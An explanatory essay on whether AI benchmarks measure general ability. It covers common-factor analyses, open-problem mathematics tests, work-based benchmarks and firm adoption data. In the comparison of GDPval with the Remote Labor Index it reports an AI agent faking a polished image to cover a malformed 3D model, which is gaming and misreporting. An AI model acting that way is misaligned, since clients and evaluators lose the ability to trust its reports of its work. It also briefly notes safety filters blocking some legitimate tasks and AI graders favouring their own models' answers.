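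AI models show a similar pattern. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis, to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are. But its direct comparisons of benchmarks also show strong agreement, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

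By contrast, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, conclude that intelligence benchmarks fail to predict what users care about. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their standing on LMArena, which reflects human preferences. A model with a higher ARC score often wasn't the one people preferred. ARC scores also didn't translate into reliable performance on tests of science questions, programming, and picking out names and other details from text.

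The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two tests with a rank correlation of 0.68 put about three pairs of models in four in the same order, so a chart of a dozen models would still show many reversals. ARC-AGI-2 was also so hard in 2025 that o3 scored 3.0%, and a test can't rank models well when many of them score close to zero. The charts give good reason not to choose a model by its ARC score, but they only weakly suggest that the scores are unrelated.

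#### Why a common factor need not be a common ability

Scores on two tasks can rise together across AI models even if success on one doesn't carry over to the other, because newer models usually have more computing power and more training data of every kind. Similarly, children aged 5 to 15 with bigger feet tend to read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher among models released years apart, since such models differ on almost any task.

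Suppose a company has separate teams improving its model at law, chemistry and coding, and no team's work helps with another team's subject. Each team raises the model's score on its own test by 20 points a year. After four years, the three scores correlate perfectly and a single factor explains all the variation, even though the model has no ability shared across the subjects.

Epoch AI calls a world like this "contingent", and one in which a single underlying ability drives all the scores "deep". Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, so finding a common factor gives little evidence for either (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

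The second component in Epoch's analysis was high for models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all Claudes. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. A similar split appeared in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are fairly small, and both models are very good at both skills, so they only slightly support the contingent view.

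The small ARC solvers are a more extreme case, since they can only solve grid puzzles. If half the systems in Epoch's data were this specialized, the common factor would be much weaker. The factor exists partly because companies choose to sell models that can do many kinds of tasks.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that is absent from their training data, and seeing whether the scores follow the common factor. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its training data is secret. Experiments that change the training are more convincing than correlations because they show cause and effect. Training Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP exercises improved its score on a different set of programming problems, and training Qwen on 25 ARC rules helped it with other ARC rules. Both results show real transfer, but between similar tasks.

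In a contingent world, developers might still reach AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. Epoch AI expects that they could keep raising all the scores in such a world, as long as they can pay for the data and computing power each improvement needs.

### Measuring breadth instead

Dhar and colleagues would rather drop the idea of a hidden ability and measure how broadly a model performs. Their basic measure is its average success over a wide range of tasks. They add a measure of how success varies with difficulty. Suppose that difficulty comes in levels $d$, that a system solves a share $p_d$ of the tasks at each level, and that $m$ is the average level weighted by success. The spread and the generality are then:

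$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\sum_d p_d\,(d-m)^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{\text{spread}}$$

The original formula treats difficulty as continuous, with an integral in place of the sum. The idea is that a general system should handle everything up to some level of difficulty, without odd gaps among the easy tasks. Here are three invented systems on tasks with ten levels of difficulty:

| Tasks the system solves | Average success | Spread | Generality |
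|---|---|---|---|
| All of levels 1 to 5, none above | 50% | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 50% | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| Everything | 100% | 9.1 | 0.11 |

The formula works as intended for the first two systems. They have the same average success, but you can predict which tasks the first one will fail. The third system solves everything, yet it gets the lowest generality score because its successes cover the widest range of difficulty. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing systems with similar average success.

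The average is more useful, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse, representative sample each time rather than a permanent list. They also extend a standard result from learning theory to calculate that testing on $n$ tasks instead of one narrows the uncertainty about new tasks by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so 25 tasks would cut it to about a fifth. This holds only if the new tasks come from the same population as the tested ones, which is usually the point in dispute.

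### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős asked or popularized and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, picked ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

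The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. It works alone, without internet access, and gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours. This avoids an omission in most announcements of AI mathematics, which report the successes but not how many problems the company tried.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Across all its attempts, Astra solved the first problem all six times and the second all four, which suggests that its success wasn't luck. With larger budgets it solved three more, and the attempts altogether cost over $220,000.

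Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers, so even within mathematics a nearly perfect score on one test didn't carry over to another. Part of the reason may be that proofs had to be written in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page AI proof whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The other problems weren't necessarily out of reach, despite the low score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

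An open problem is a new instance for everyone, including the developer, but the kind of task is familiar because models have trained on many proofs. Astra could also consult 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to an existing method, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

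### The proofs of autumn 2026

Some much bigger results followed. Two of the problems involved are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a stepping stone toward it. This is what outsiders had checked, according to reports up to late November:

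| Claimed result | Announced | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down (OpenAI) | September 8 | Mathematicians believe the proof is correct |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (OpenAI) | October 6 | Researchers have studied it and found many familiar ideas |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude) | November 20 | Several independent programs accepted the Lean proof |
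| Stronger Navier–Stokes result (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | November 20 | None reported, and a numerical certificate that the proof needs was missing |

The Riemann proof has the strongest support. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's core checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

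Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone must also check that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Reports conflict on whether outsiders did this. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the two teams behind the November proofs had said the statement was correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community checked the statement on November 21, and that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks. The second account seems more likely, since the community's joint statement expressed full confidence in the proof of the hypothesis itself. The Clay Institute won't consider a prize until at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the proof.

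It is harder to tell how much of this the models did alone. Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude for about six weeks, though he wrote that by the end Claude had "far outpaced me". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, it began after OpenAI heard rumors that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians had also expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Clay problem to be solved. Knowing that a problem is within reach helps in deciding where to use that much computing power.

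We also don't know yet how new the ideas in these proofs are. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says the quasi-Riemann proof combines things that people had toyed with but not put together. His first impression is that the Riemann proof is different. If he is right, it will be hard to explain that proof as a rearrangement of known methods. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it.

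### Fields where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program can check whether a proof is correct. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 5,000 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of at least one correct proof, and the proof checker Lean can pick it out from the thousands of failures. In a field without such a checker, users would have to find the few good answers themselves, and the model would be nearly useless. Developers can also use a checker during training, to reward a model for correct answers on an enormous number of practice problems.

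We should therefore expect AI to be further ahead in mathematics and coding than in most other work, even if its general ability is modest. That raises the second number in the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing such proofs if general ability hasn't risen much. The proofs still show that models can do more than repeat answers they have seen. And finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely takes some abilities that are useful elsewhere, such as keeping track of a very long argument.

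Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers two possibilities: the proof may mean that superintelligence is close, or AI may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. A couple gets only one attempt at a wedding, and no program can check whether the seating plan separates relatives who don't get along.

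## Tests built from real work

Several groups now test AI on work that people do for a living, such as writing a legal brief or drawing a floor plan, and on everyday chores such as choosing a kindergarten. They want to know how useful a model could be before firms adopt it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) notes that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so figures on use and economic growth lag behind what a technology can do. Scores vary widely between these tests. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on a test of everyday tasks, while no model scored above 12% on a test of expert work.

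### Assignments and projects that come with the files

Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose up to five occupations that consist mostly of digital work and have the highest total wages. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, based on real work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the expert's finished work, which typically takes about four hours to produce. The model gets all the context it needs in the prompt and the files.

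Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the model's work with the expert's, without being told which is which. This blinding is imperfect, because Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, graders judged 47.6% of its work at least as good as the expert's.

Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to an expert's, they rated about half of it acceptable but weaker than the expert's. They rated 29% bad or worse, including 3% that would be catastrophic in real use, and judged the other 23% better than the expert's.

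To convert scores into time saved, Patwardhan and colleagues suppose that an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough:

$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time to review its work, $H$ is the time the expert needs alone, and $w$ is the model's win rate. On average, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Although GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With these review times, a model needs a win rate of about 28% before it saves any time, so GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

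OpenAI has since built GDPval v2 for its own use, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This difference is a sign of improvement, but it doesn't measure how close either model is to a professional.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance jobs. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of the 240 projects from people who had completed them for clients on the freelancing site Upwork. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analysis, and are worth over $140,000 in total. The agent gets the client's brief and the files needed for the job. Human evaluators then decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable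 client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had tried checklists of requirements, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 38, or 15.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Import AI (2026) dates this jump to July 2026. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%.

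The newer agents also had better harnesses, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Some of the rise since 2025 must come from these changes. But Opus 4.8 had a similar setup to Fable 5, with a smaller budget, and completed only about half as many projects, so the model evidently matters a lot.

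### Expert projects and everyday chores

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is broader, with over 1,000 tasks from 55 subfields of non-physical work. More than 250 industry experts helped develop it, and graders can verify the outcomes of the tasks. Yiyou Sun, one of its core authors, said the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. In summer 2026, leading agents completed about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. On the hardest tier, the systems tested fully completed less than 1% of tasks on average.

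In November 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on this test and Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, at about 5% of Fable's cost per task. These are differences in partial credit, so we can't add them to the earlier figure of one in four. GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was involved. The exclusion is unlikely to explain Astra's lead, because Fable would have had to average about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the others to close the gap.

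GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on November 2, requires models to look for the facts they need. Under30CEO describes a finance task in which a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to search about 2,000 files. Fourteen specialist partners supplied the tasks, which cover eleven fields and have a default limit of eight hours each. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest model overall, and the top score was 12%. Nearly every model scored zero in both finance and law.

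SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects AI to earn money soonest and left out government, real estate and insurance, so the 12% is not an estimate of how much of the economy's work AI can do. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, which means some failures don't reflect a lack of ability.

LifeVal is OpenAI's test of everyday tasks. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people and had about 100 users write tasks, along with the personal context they would give an assistant and a rubric for judging the result. The users had to show they knew what a good answer looked like. Someone proposing a financial planning task, for example, needed several years' experience working with an adviser. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% overall. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall and 93.1%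 on finding a kindergarten after a move. In November the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol passed Astra's score. OpenAI designed the test and used it on its own models, so these results need outside confirmation more than most.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on another

GPT-5 was close to the best model on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. The two tests are more similar than you would expect from these scores.

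| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |
| Context | supplied | supplied |
| Comparison | a professional's work | a professional's work, plus what a client would accept |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Agreement among graders | 71% | over 94% |
| Typical results | documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio |

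Both tests supply the context and use a professional's work as the standard, so those features can't explain much of the gap. The kind of work probably explains more. Much of the Remote Labor Index requires an agent to operate graphics software and notice when the result looks wrong, and a model that is weak at this could still write an excellent legal memo. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and then used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of the room.

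#### Context given or to be found

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context by shortening their prompts to an average of 42% of the original length. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing details.

SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval for putting every detail in the prompt, since gathering context is a large part of most jobs. Other tests require agents to find context themselves. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, set in 33 simulated workplaces with the data and software a person would use. AutomationBench, one of the tests surveyed in *ShellBench* (2026), also includes misleading records.

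Making a model search isn't always the fairer test. Someone who has worked at a firm for years already knows which of its 2,000 files matter, and GDPval's prompts give the model some of that knowledge. In GDPx, the model is more like a new employee. GDPval is a reasonable test of whether a model can help an expert who writes clear instructions, but replacing the expert would also require the skills that GDPx tests.

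Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes work that depends on talking to other people. *Work Agents* (2026) notes that expert-designed tasks make difficulty easy to control but may miss some of the interaction in a real assignment. A freelancer, for example, can ask the client to explain an unclear brief.

#### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

An all-or-nothing score can rise much faster than one with partial credit. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model's chance of meeting each one rises from 95% to 99%, its average partial-credit score rises by only four percentage points, but its chance of meeting all 20 rises from 36% to 82%. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index could therefore come from fairly modest improvements at many steps.

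APEX-Agents reports how often an agent succeeds on all eight attempts at a task, which is an even stricter test. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed on all eight only 17% of the time.

The right scoring rule depends on what the user can do with imperfect work. A market report that misses one of 20 points may still save someone an afternoon. A legal brief with an invented citation could be worse than no brief. Such a brief scores zero on the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that OpenAI cites.

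#### Length of task

On GDPval, models win most often on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. METR assumes the same pattern in its time horizon measure. But on the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall with task length and may rise slightly. The Center for AI Safety explains that models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours.

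This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because GDPval also mixes very different occupations. Opus 4.8 completed only 20 projects, so a moderate decline would be easy to miss. If we divide the projects into five groups by length, each group has about four successes on average.

#### Agreement among graders

GDPval's graders score the model's work as 1 if it is better than the expert's, 0 if it is worse and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Two graders who chose "better" or "worse" by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so 71% agreement is only moderately better than chance.

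The Remote Labor Index's 94% agreement between evaluators is much higher, but it is weak evidence that they agree on which few projects deserve to pass, because almost all projects fail. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

Grading errors also pull a model's win rate in direct comparisons toward 50%. If graders give the wrong verdict one time in five, a model whose work is truly better 30% of the time will score 38%. Such errors may explain some of GPT-5's apparent closeness to the experts.

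AI graders are cheaper than human ones but can badly misjudge the quality of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times the scores from human evaluators. It still ranked the models well overall, so it could help track relative progress. OpenAI's AI grader for GDPval agrees with human experts 66% of the time, but it does worse on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own answers too highly.

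### New tasks in familiar occupations

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are probably new to the models, because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 private and the project descriptions don't appear in web searches. Anyone can now download the prompts and files for the 220 tasks behind GDPval's published scores, so a high score from a later model is weaker evidence that it can do unfamiliar work. Agents' Last Exam keeps adding tasks, which should make memorized answers less useful.

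Even hidden tasks are usually new examples of familiar types of work, because developers know that customers want financial models and slide decks. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 that the company trained further to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. Prompting GPT-5 to check its formatting and correctness also raised its win rate by five points.

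Chollet would discount these gains as the result of preparation, but they could matter a lot under OpenAI's charter, since people in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The two views would differ less if training on these occupations also improved a model's work in others, such as land surveying or museum curation. That improvement would be evidence of transfer, and the work would still have economic value.

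The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence of this kind because it covers so many types of project. But Fable 5 could have improved by practicing with the same sorts of design and video software, without getting any better at learning a new trade.

### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI test

In January 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a test that would be realistic and hard to prepare for. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) argues that developers tune their models to any fixed test, at least indirectly. The original Turing test avoids this problem because the judge can ask anything, but it rewards a machine for seeming human. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, imitating human typing errors helped.

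Ng's version, the Turing-AGI test, would work like this:

1. A judge designs several days of work that someone could do remotely, and doesn't reveal it in advance.
2. The AI system or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access, a browser and software such as Zoom.
3. The judge can include a period of training, for example as a call center operator.
4. The AI system or professional then does the job, taking calls in this example, and gets feedback along the way.
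5. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

The training period is the most interesting part because it would test learning, which matters most to Chollet, on the kind of work that matters under OpenAI's charter. A model might have to learn a company's procedures on Monday, use them on Tuesday and correct its mistakes on Wednesday. In GDPval, a model can succeed using only what it already knew.

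The result depends heavily on which job the judge chooses. Customer service, Ng's own example, is one of GDPval's 44 occupations, so everything but the details of the company could be familiar to a model. One job is also too few to show generality. A system that could do 60% of the jobs judges might choose would have a 60% chance of passing one test, but only a 0.6% chance of passing ten in a row. Once a judge has used a job, developers can prepare for it, so comparing next year's model with this year's would require new jobs of similar difficulty.

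A forum post about the proposal, *The Batch*, asks whether people can design a test new enough to avoid familiar patterns. They probably can't, but a human professional also relies on familiar patterns when starting a new job, so the work in the test only needs to be as unfamiliar to the system as it is to the person.

Nobody appears to have run the Turing-AGI test. Ng mentioned a competition only as a possibility, and said it would be useful even if every system failed, because it would reduce the hype about AGI. Some newer benchmarks include parts of his idea. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents a series of connected professional assignments, so they can use what they learned from earlier ones. It also describes ClawMark, in which a job lasts several simulated days and the online services involved change between turns. But both use tasks chosen in advance, so developers can still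 prepare for the kinds of work they contain.

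## What the spread of AI agents at work does and does not show

A firm that tries out an AI agent is running a rough version of Ng's test. It gives the agent a job from its own files and finds out over the next few months whether the agent can do it. Developers can't train on one hospital's billing disputes unless the hospital shares them. A buyer that misjudges the agent also loses money, unlike a benchmark's graders. If firms in many industries keep paying for agents, that looks like evidence of ability on a larger scale than any test designer could afford.

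But firms also buy products because the price has fallen, so the share of firms using AI can rise even if the AI hasn't improved. The share can also stay flat while AI improves, because a regulation or an old database can stop firms from adopting products that work.

### Who treats adoption as a sign

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, would rather judge AI by the economy than by tests. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* reports that he pointed to growth of about 2% a year in developed countries as a sign that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy. "The real benchmark is the world growing at 10%," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says there is an 'overbuild' of AI systems*. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

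Growth of 10% would be strong evidence that AI had become enormously useful, because little else could cause it, but weaker evidence that AI had general intelligence. Nadella himself compares AI to the steam engine, which changed the economy without being intelligent.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks AI already meets one commercial standard, the ability to run a billion-dollar company. On a podcast in March 2026, the host Lex Fridman asked him how long it would take to build an AI that could do this, and suggested five, ten or twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang answered, as TechSpot reports. He added, in a passage quoted by Lockwood, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." On that reading, an agent would meet the standard even if its app made a fortune one summer and then collapsed.

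A success like that might owe a lot to luck. Suppose a million agents each launch an app, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar hit. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, even if none of them is good at running a company. The market would pick out the winner, much as Lean picks out the one correct proof from thousands of failures. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, Kahn (2026) contrasts Huang's claim with recent papers in which researchers say AGI hasn't arrived and propose new ways to measure it.

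Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to treat AGI as a milestone. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a company's announcement of AGI, on any definition, would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. If AGI were so momentous, they suggest, it should be obvious when someone had built it. They argue that a capable system has little economic effect until other people find ways to use it, which takes many further inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: methods, such as language models; products, such as a code editor built on a language model; early adoption, such as people making simple apps with that editor; and adaptation, when habits and organizations change. He sees a big gap between models and products, and says that tests of models don't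 show whether the products are useful.

Because firms need further inventions to benefit from AI models, flat earnings are weak evidence that the models lack ability. For the same reason, fast adoption is weaker evidence of recent progress. A firm that starts using AI in 2026 may be responding to a product that finally makes good use of what models could do in 2024.

Chollet would say that an AI agent that processes a firm's invoices shows skill, not intelligence. Someone who accepts the economic definition in OpenAI's charter would count it as progress toward general intelligence, but would still need to know whether firms adopt AI because it has become more capable or for some other reason.

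### Ability, price and permission

Take an invented task that is worth $20 to a firm if an AI does it properly. The AI succeeds 70% of the time. Each failure costs the firm $10, and checking each result costs $3. If $p$ is the success rate, $V$ the value of a success, $L$ the loss from a failure, $c$ the cost of checking and $a$ the price of the AI, the firm's average gain per task is:

$$\text{gain} = pV - (1-p)L - c - a$$

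With these numbers, the successes are worth $14 on average, the failures cost $3 and the checking costs another $3, which leaves $8 before the firm pays for the AI. If the AI costs $10 per task, the firm loses $2 each time and won't use it. If the price falls to $1 with no change in the model, the firm gains $7 each time and will use it as often as it can.

Other changes can have the same effect, and some can reverse it:

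| Situation | Success rate | Price of AI | Checking and approval | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | $10 | $3 | −$2 |
| The price falls | 70% | $1 | $3 | $7 |
| A better model at the old price | 80% | $10 | $3 | $1 |
| Better software for checking | 70% | $10 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| A much better model, but a licensed professional must approve each result for $20 | 95% | $1 | $23 | −$5.50 |

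Someone who knows only that the firm has started using AI can't tell which of the middle three rows applies. In the last row, the model is much better and costs a tenth as much as before, but the firm still doesn't use it.

Old computer systems can also block adoption. Suppose there is no approval rule, so the 95% model earns the firm $14.50 per task, but connecting it to the firm's old records system costs $100,000. An insurer with 100,000 such tasks a year would recover that cost in less than a month. A small office with 1,000 tasks a year would need almost seven years, and by then it will probably have replaced both the records system and the model.

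Cheaper AI is a kind of progress that users care about. A price cut can reflect a technical advance, such as a small model that can do what only a large one could do before. But a lower price widens the use of an ability that already existed. To learn about general ability from adoption, we'd want to see firms use AI for things it couldn't do before at any price.

### Use, activity and output

In the US Census Bureau's surveys, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Over roughly the same months, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 54% to over 90%. Large organizations are further ahead in adopting AI. Among McKinsey's respondents from large organizations, 40% were scaling up agents, a more demanding standard than using AI at all, although McKinsey's respondents are not a random sample of firms. One possible reason for the gap, illustrated by the insurer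 and the small office, is that large firms can spread the cost of setting up AI over more work.

The share of firms using AI is a crude measure. It counts a firm where one person uses a chatbot the same as a firm where agents do half the work. It also doesn't show whether the firm benefits, and most organizations in the McKinsey survey still reported no effect on earnings.

Programming has the best data on what happens between using AI and earning money from it. In one study, pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised releases of finished software by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before.

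Some of the extra activity per release may go into better software, but some may go into ideas that come to nothing. A reader commenting on a post by Thomas Kwa describes a company that can now use AI to test more product ideas in code at lower cost, but finds good ones about as often as before.

#### Buyers can misjudge what they bought

Adoption is evidence of capability only if buyers can tell whether a system works. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

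If a manager had asked these programmers whether to renew the firm's subscription, they would have said it was well worth the money. The slowdown is out of date, since the trial used models from early 2025, and it may never have applied to people working on code they didn't know. The programmers' misjudgment of how much AI helped them is a more lasting worry, because it is a human error that could persist as the models change.

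In a follow-up by METR (2026), programmers from its first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Widespread adoption had made the speedup harder to measure, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They declined to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so METR thought its estimates probably understated the speedup.

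Firms have better information than an individual's impression because they can count sales and missed deadlines. A customer who renews for a third year is better evidence that AI helps than one who signs up for a trial. But the flat earnings figure suggests that many firms still believe AI helps without being able to see the benefit in their accounts.

### What people actually delegate

A rise in adoption is better evidence of general ability if it covers many different tasks. A thousand firms that each use the same model for a different task are much better evidence than a million firms that use AI to summarize meetings, because summarizing meetings demonstrates only one ability.

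Anthropic's Economic Index comes closest to measuring this. Anthropic samples conversations with its model Claude, uses software to sort them by task, and matches the tasks to occupations. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations, compared with about 0.3% if people had used Claude equally for every task. The share of the ten most common tasks had fallen to 19% by February 2026, according to the March edition (Anthropic, 2026).

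Use therefore seems to have become more varied over those three months. Some of this apparent change could come from programmers moving their work from the chatbot to Claude Code, Anthropic's separate tool for coding agents. The remaining conversations would then look more varied even if nobody had used Claude for anything new. New customers also bring new tasks, even if the model could have done those tasks a year earlier. And a conversation about a task doesn't show that Claude did it well. In the January edition, Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer, as it does on benchmarks.

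AI use is still uneven across types of work. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their conversations. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, similar to those occupations' share of Claude's use but far above their 4% share of US employment. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers apparently use Claude mostly for other things. Many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. Jobs such as construction and food preparation hardly appear, but this is weak evidence about cognitive ability, because a model without a body can't do them however intelligent it is.

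Over a third of the respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. This forecast comes from frequent users of one product, and the trial with the 16 programmers shows that people can badly misjudge even work they have just finished.

#### How much people leave to the AI

In September 2025, 77% of what companies did with Claude through its programming interface involved automation, often with whole tasks delegated, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025). Firms use that interface to build Claude into their own software, so it attracts tasks that someone has already decided to automate. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a company's work Claude could do.

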